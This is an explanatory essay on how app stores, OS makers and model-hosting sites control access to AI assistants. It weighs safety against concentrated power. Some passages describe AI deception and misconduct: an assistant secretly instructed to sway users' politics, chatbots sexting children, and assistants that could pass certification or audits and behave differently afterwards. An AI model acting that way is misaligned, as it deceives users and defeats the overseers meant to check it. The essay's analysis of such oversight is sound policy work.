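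The best open-weight models are too large for people to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At 4 bits each, they would fill the memory of about 19 H100 data-centre chips, so nearly everyone who uses the model goes through a company that runs it on servers. These companies can filter requests and refuse customers, but a refused customer can try another company, perhaps in a different country. Models that fit on a laptop are much smaller and usually less capable.

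### Who stays out of reach

Small models are still enough for some serious harms. A good gaming PC can run an image generator that makes fake nudes, and no app store or phone maker would know. A fraudster can use a local language model to write thousands of convincing letters. People with more money and skill can rent servers to run larger models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 (summarised in its *Open-weight models*) that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from China, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Google can't stop an attacker from using GLM this way by changing what it allows on Android.

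Distributors have much more influence over harms that depend on convenience. A teenager who finds a nudify app by searching for "undress" may never look for an image model to run on a PC. Similarly, someone who gets bad medical advice from the assistant that came with the phone may never look for another model.

The formula shows how differently a block can affect these groups. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 1% of them are determined to misuse it. As before, 70% of each group depend on the phone app. If 40% of those ordinary users switch when the app stops working, the number of ordinary users falls by 42%, from 990,000 to 574,200. If 95% of those determined misusers switch, the number of misusers falls by 3.5%, from 10,000 to 9,650. These numbers are invented. A block on a nudify app would look better because the app has few harmless users to lose.

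#### What model-hosting sites can do

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. These sites can remove a model, check its files for malicious code, or require people to log in and accept the developer's terms before downloading it. They can't monitor how people use the model after that or take back their copies.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of real people, mostly on Civitai, a site for image models. Together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that by July, users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The ban probably made these models harder for casual users to find, but it couldn't remove the copies that people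 already had.

Limiting downloads to approved people can also easily fail. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a copy that anyone could download.

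## Whether these controls serve safety oversight or concentrate power

Apple and Google have a lot of influence over people who use whichever AI app is easiest to get, though they can't stop someone from running an open-weight model at home. Some regulators and campaigners want them to use that influence to make AI safer. The same influence would let the two companies, or a government that pressured them, decide which AI systems most people can use and what those systems say.

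### The case for oversight by distributors

In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its AI characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Between 17 and 18 November, the app disappeared from all 51 national App Stores that carried it (Faisal, 2026, *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*). Talkie's developer is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company MiniMax, so an Australian regulator would have had to pursue a foreign company, and any order it won would have applied only in Australia.

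Distributors can also put pressure on developers who ignore regulators. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia* entry for October 2025 records that Apple and Google removed OmeTV, which pairs strangers at random for video chats, for allegedly breaking an Australian safety standard. OmeTV isn't an AI app, but the same method would work on a chatbot. Apple and Google already have reviewers, malware scanners and the power to close developers' accounts, while a new regulator might need years to build anything similar.

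Talkie also shows the limits of this kind of oversight. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that Apple acted after journalists asked it for comment, so its own reviewers either hadn't found the problem or hadn't acted on it. A week later the app was still on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. Installed copies on iPhones kept working, so the removal did little for children already using the app.

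### Who wants it, and in what form

Australia has the most developed version of these controls. Since 9 March 2026, chatbot providers there have had to keep pornography, extreme violence and material about self-harm and eating disorders from under-18s, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The online safety regulator, eSafety, said it might also act against app stores and search engines that give access to non-compliant services, according to The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). App stores must also, for example, prevent under-18s from downloading apps rated R18+ (eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*). The developer remains mainly responsible for a chatbot's answers, and the store is a second safeguard.

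American demands on Apple and Google have mostly come after the harm. TechSpot reports that San Francisco's city attorney accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography because they host nudify apps, process the payments and keep a share of the revenue. In May 2026, 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the companies, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group unrelated to Epic Games. By November, lawmakers were threatening action in Congress (AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple*, 2026).

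All these proposals concern sexual material or children, where a reviewer can often see the harm on the screen. None of them involves Apple or Google checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which would take specialists and much longer tests.

*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026), a brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, would instead make app developers accountable for young people's safety. Operating systems would have only a narrow duty to pass on age signals in some circumstances, and app stores would have no such duty when the aim is to give children safer settings.

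Australia's experience with companion chatbots supports this view. After the regulator, eSafety, questioned several developers directly, Character.AI introduced age checks and removed its chat function for under-18s, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. No app store had to remove anything. eSafety also found that the developers had relied on app store ratings or users' stated ages instead of robust age checks. A store's rating can therefore give a developer an excuse for weaker age checks.

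### When the overseer sells a rival product

A distributor that is deciding whether to suspend an assistant has to weigh two possible mistakes. Suspension does more good than harm if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that leaving a dangerous assistant available for a day does nine times as much harm as withholding a safe one from users for a day. A neutral overseer should then suspend an assistant if it is more than 10% likely to be dangerous.

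Google may give less weight to C, users' loss from a suspension, when the assistant is ChatGPT, because some people who lose ChatGPT will switch to Google's Gemini. If Google counts only a tenth of that loss, it will suspend ChatGPT when the probability of danger is just over 1%. A store that earns commissions from an app might instead treat C as nine times larger than it is, and wait until the probability reaches 50% before suspending it.

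The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a distributor can be too harsh with competitors and too lenient with profitable apps. *The Drive For Age Assurance Is Turning App Stores Into Childhood Regulators* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, who says reviewers' pay depends on getting apps into the store and keeping developers happy. Veale cites review times of about 13 minutes per app at Apple and six at Samsung's Galaxy Store, where he says staff usually don't open the app.

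Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a distributor has acted for safety or for money. Apple's threat to remove Grok became public only months later, and The Next Web notes that the threat helped explain a series of seemingly inconsistent changes by xAI. Apple relied on a guideline against "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, which could cover much more than fake nudes.

Musk was already accusing Apple of favouring OpenAI. In August 2025, he asked why Apple left X and Grok out of its "Must Have" apps even though Grok ranked fifth among all apps, according to Fortune (2025). If Apple had removed Grok in January, it would have had good safety reasons, but outsiders couldn't have ruled out a commercial motive.

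### What legal scholars feared before AI assistants

Jonathan Zittrain, an internet law scholar, argued in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) that devices that stay connected to their makers, which he called tethered appliances, are easy for governments to control. Because a maker can change such a device after selling it, a court can order the maker to do so. In 2006, for example, after the satellite company EchoStar lost a patent case, an American judge ordered it to disable recording on most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on hold.

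Zittrain also discussed a case in which the FBI had a company use the emergency microphone in a customer's car to listen to conversations. An appeals court ruled against the FBI in 2003, but mainly because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. The court's reasoning might not protect someone with an AI assistant, because a phone that already listens for a wake word could record its owner without interrupting anything.

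Seth Kreimer, a constitutional lawyer, explained in *Censorship by Proxy* (2006) why officials target intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's speech. He called them the weakest link. A speaker may fight for a message, but an intermediary loses little by dropping it. For example, an app store that earns $1,000 a year from a small app has no commercial reason to spend $50,000 on lawyers to keep it.

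*Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), by the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin, describes how governments have long punished speakers and publishers but now also pressure the companies that own communications infrastructure. Those companies may block lawful speech to protect themselves, which Balkin calls collateral censorship.

Apple's removal of ICEBlock fits this account well. The senators who wanted Grok removed complained that Apple and Google were slow to act on it, though they had acted quickly against apps for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security (Senator Ron Wyden's office). But if stores become quicker to obey officials, they will also be quicker to obey later ones, whatever those officials want removed.

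Intermediaries can also spread a mistake widely. A 2002 Pennsylvania law made internet providers block websites that contained child abuse images. Providers often did this by blocking IP addresses that many websites shared. They blocked more than a million innocent websites while trying to block fewer than 400 illegal ones, and a federal court struck down the law in 2004. A faulty safety filter in an operating system update could likewise affect every phone that installs it.

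These scholars identified real dangers, but they didn't show that every government order through an intermediary is wrong. Congress debated the TikTok law in public and the Supreme Court reviewed it, whereas neither Congress nor a court reviewed the request to remove ICEBlock before Apple complied.

### How far a familiar assistant could change opinions

Whoever controls an assistant's system prompt could also try to influence its users' politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with an assistant they built. American registered voters used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

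The first group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant, but at the end the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
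|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden instructions had little effect partly because people rarely gave the assistant an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. When it did, it typically wrote only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Greater exposure didn't seem to increase the effect, since people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

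The effects are much larger when people agree to discuss politics with a model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

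Their study also suggests that persuasive chatbots won't be scarce. Additional training raised the effect of a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. If almost anyone can make a persuasive chatbot, the advantage goes to companies that can get people to talk to theirs.

An operating-system owner has more ways to start those conversations than an ordinary developer does. After five weeks, only a third of the first group in Velez and colleagues' experiment had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later, the share had risen to 60%. Apple and Google could do something similar with notifications and lock-screen suggestions, though prompting more conversations might still change few minds.

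A small effect could matter in a close election. If 10 million voters used an assistant with hidden instructions, a change of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes. But the estimate is uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000. The researchers also chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the effect might be smaller for abortion or immigration. It might also be larger in practice, because the researchers changed only the system prompt and told the assistant to be subtle, while a company could also train the model to persuade.

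People in the first group rated their assistant as slightly more biased than people with the ordinary assistant did, and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this loss of business would discourage manipulation. It would probably discourage OpenAI more than Apple or Google, because a ChatGPT user can easily open another app, while someone who distrusts Siri may have to give up useful functions or buy another phone.

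### When influence becomes concentrated power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the worst outcome as one in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the result is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They think one way this could happen is through control over the AI systems that give people their information.

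Apple and Google are far from that today. People can reach ChatGPT through a website, and courts have ruled against both companies. Entrenchment is the more plausible long-term worry. If people come to rely on assistants to read their messages, choose their news and spend their money, a phone that fully supports only one assistant will be much harder to give up.

Stead and Hobbs also point out that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and that AI could reduce this need. Today, if Apple's managers wanted Siri to favour a political party, they would have to ask engineers, who might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents wrote and checked Siri's instructions, far fewer people could object.

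There is less agreement about whether control over distribution will lead to control over AI. A speaker argued in an address published by Brookings in January 2026 that the largest technology companies are using their computing power, data and distribution to dominate AI as well. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes this kind of argument, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been far less likely to succeed if established companies could simply transfer their dominance. Their success is weaker evidence about assistants that have to operate other apps.

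A competitor also doesn't help someone who can't switch to it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power is most harmful when people can't understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change providers or get a review.

### Five decisions compared

The table applies similar questions to five disputes about access to phones, stores and messaging.

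| Episode | Who decided | Published standard | Appeal | Commercial gain for the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android certification | Google and certifiers it approves | Conditions in the EU decision; Google's detailed terms due by May 2027 | A body Google appoints, or a complaint to the Commission | Possible: Gemini competes with the applicants |
| Demand to remove Grok | Apple, under pressure from senators; Google's role is unclear | Apple's broad content guidelines | To Apple | Mixed: Apple earns commissions from apps but has a partnership with OpenAI |
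| TikTok law | Congress, then the president by not enforcing it | A statute | The courts, which upheld the ban | None for Congress; American investors took over the business |
| DeepSeek removals | Unclear in Italy; DeepSeek and the regulator in South Korea; left to Apple and Google in Germany | Data protection law | The courts for a regulator's order; the store's complaints process for its own decision | None for the regulators; possible for Google |
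| WhatsApp's exclusion of chatbots | Meta | Meta's own terms | Complaints to competition authorities | Likely: Meta AI stayed |

All five had some published standard, so publishing one clearly isn't enough. Rivals could read in Meta's terms exactly what it would no longer allow, but Meta had written those terms and could change them at will. It matters more whether someone other than the decision-maker wrote the standard and can overrule the decision.

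The column on commercial gain favours governments because it leaves out political gain. The president earned no commission from TikTok, but his promise not to enforce the law gave him influence over the companies that relied on that promise.

Appeals often came too late to help the weaker side. Rivals outside Italy went 145 days without free access to WhatsApp before the Commission ordered Meta to restore it. A small assistant with most of its users on WhatsApp might not have survived that long.

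*Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) suggests testing whether a platform's restrictions address demonstrable risks to security, privacy or reliability, and whether they selectively harm rival agents while exempting its own. Meta did badly on this test because it cited technical pressures but kept its own assistant in WhatsApp. Apple did better with Grok because its ban on sexualised images of real people applies to every developer, though it gave xAI more chances than it gives many small developers. Google will pass only if Gemini has to meet the same standards as ChatGPT and Claude.

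These episodes became famous because people objected to them. They can't show how often distributors make good safety decisions that nobody disputes.

### What safeguards would fix, and what they would cost

Independent certifiers would address Google's conflict of interest most directly, because they don't gain users when ChatGPT fails a test. But they know less than Google about new attacks on Android, and they may be lenient if developers choose and pay them. If a developer submits a malicious assistant to five certifiers, each with an independent 2% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one approves it is almost 10%. A shared record of rejections would reduce this risk.

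Published criteria make decisions less arbitrary if outsiders can test them. In its 2025 decision on Apple, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, the Commission wrote that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power". It also said that Apple couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust them. A requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened" doesn't meet this standard until Google sets a pass mark. Publishing the whole test would help attackers, who could train an assistant to pass it and behave differently afterwards. Google could publish the pass mark and the kinds of attack it tests, but keep the test emails secret and change them regularly.

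Developers also need to know why their app was removed and have a way to appeal. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires app stores to explain a removal, handle complaints free of charge and let developers take a dispute to an outside body. The explanation must say, where relevant, whether the store acted on a formal notice. That makes government involvement easier to discover, but an informal request, such as a phone call from an official, may leave no record. Explanations also take staff time, and detailed ones could help scammers avoid detection, though a store can usually describe what an app did wrong without revealing how it found out.

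In an emergency, a time limit on suspensions works better than an appeal beforehand, because delay would be dangerous if an assistant were already sending out users' private photos. Google could suspend the assistant at once, but the suspension would end after seven days unless an outside body confirmed it. If such a rule had applied to WhatsApp, a wrongful exclusion would have lasted about a twentieth as long. The outside body would need enough experts to decide within a week. Otherwise it would either let dangerous assistants return or approve whatever Google recommended.

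To separate safety decisions from commercial ones, Google could forbid its certification staff from reporting to anyone responsible for Gemini, much as banks separate analysts from traders. But outsiders would have trouble verifying this, and it could exclude the people who build Gemini, who may know the most about attacks on agents. Publishing Gemini's results on the same certification test would be a simpler check.

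A government could remove the commercial conflict by making the decision itself and requiring the store to carry it out, as China does with its registration rule. This arrangement would also make political censorship easiest. In a country with independent courts and a narrow statute, that risk may be acceptable for fake nudes of real people, which are fairly easy to define. The risk would be much harder to justify for "harmful" political answers.

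Limits on distributors can also weaken security. ICLE's *Opening Pandora's Interface*, written before the Android decision, warned that an assistant's access to the screen and speakers might face weaker security limits than installing an app from outside the store. The warning still applies to live access to the microphone, camera and screen, which the final decision left outside the certification scheme. Google therefore can't use certification to block either rivals or malicious apps from this feature.

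These safeguards mainly protect other companies' AI systems and wouldn't reveal a political instruction in Siri's or Gemini's own system prompt. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* asks how users could know that an agent isn't filtering the news to serve hidden commercial or political interests. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, since hidden persuasion has to appear in what the assistant tells people.

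An audit wouldn't delay emergency action or open the phone to attackers, but it would need careful design. Auditors who asked the experimental assistant 100 ordinary questions might have seen only three or four mentions of basic income. They would do better to ask about jobs and welfare and repeat the questions over time. They would also need accounts with different histories, because the assistant's arguments depended on what each person already believed. The auditors would have to look like ordinary users, or a company could show them a harmless version, as the disguised nudify apps did with inspectors.
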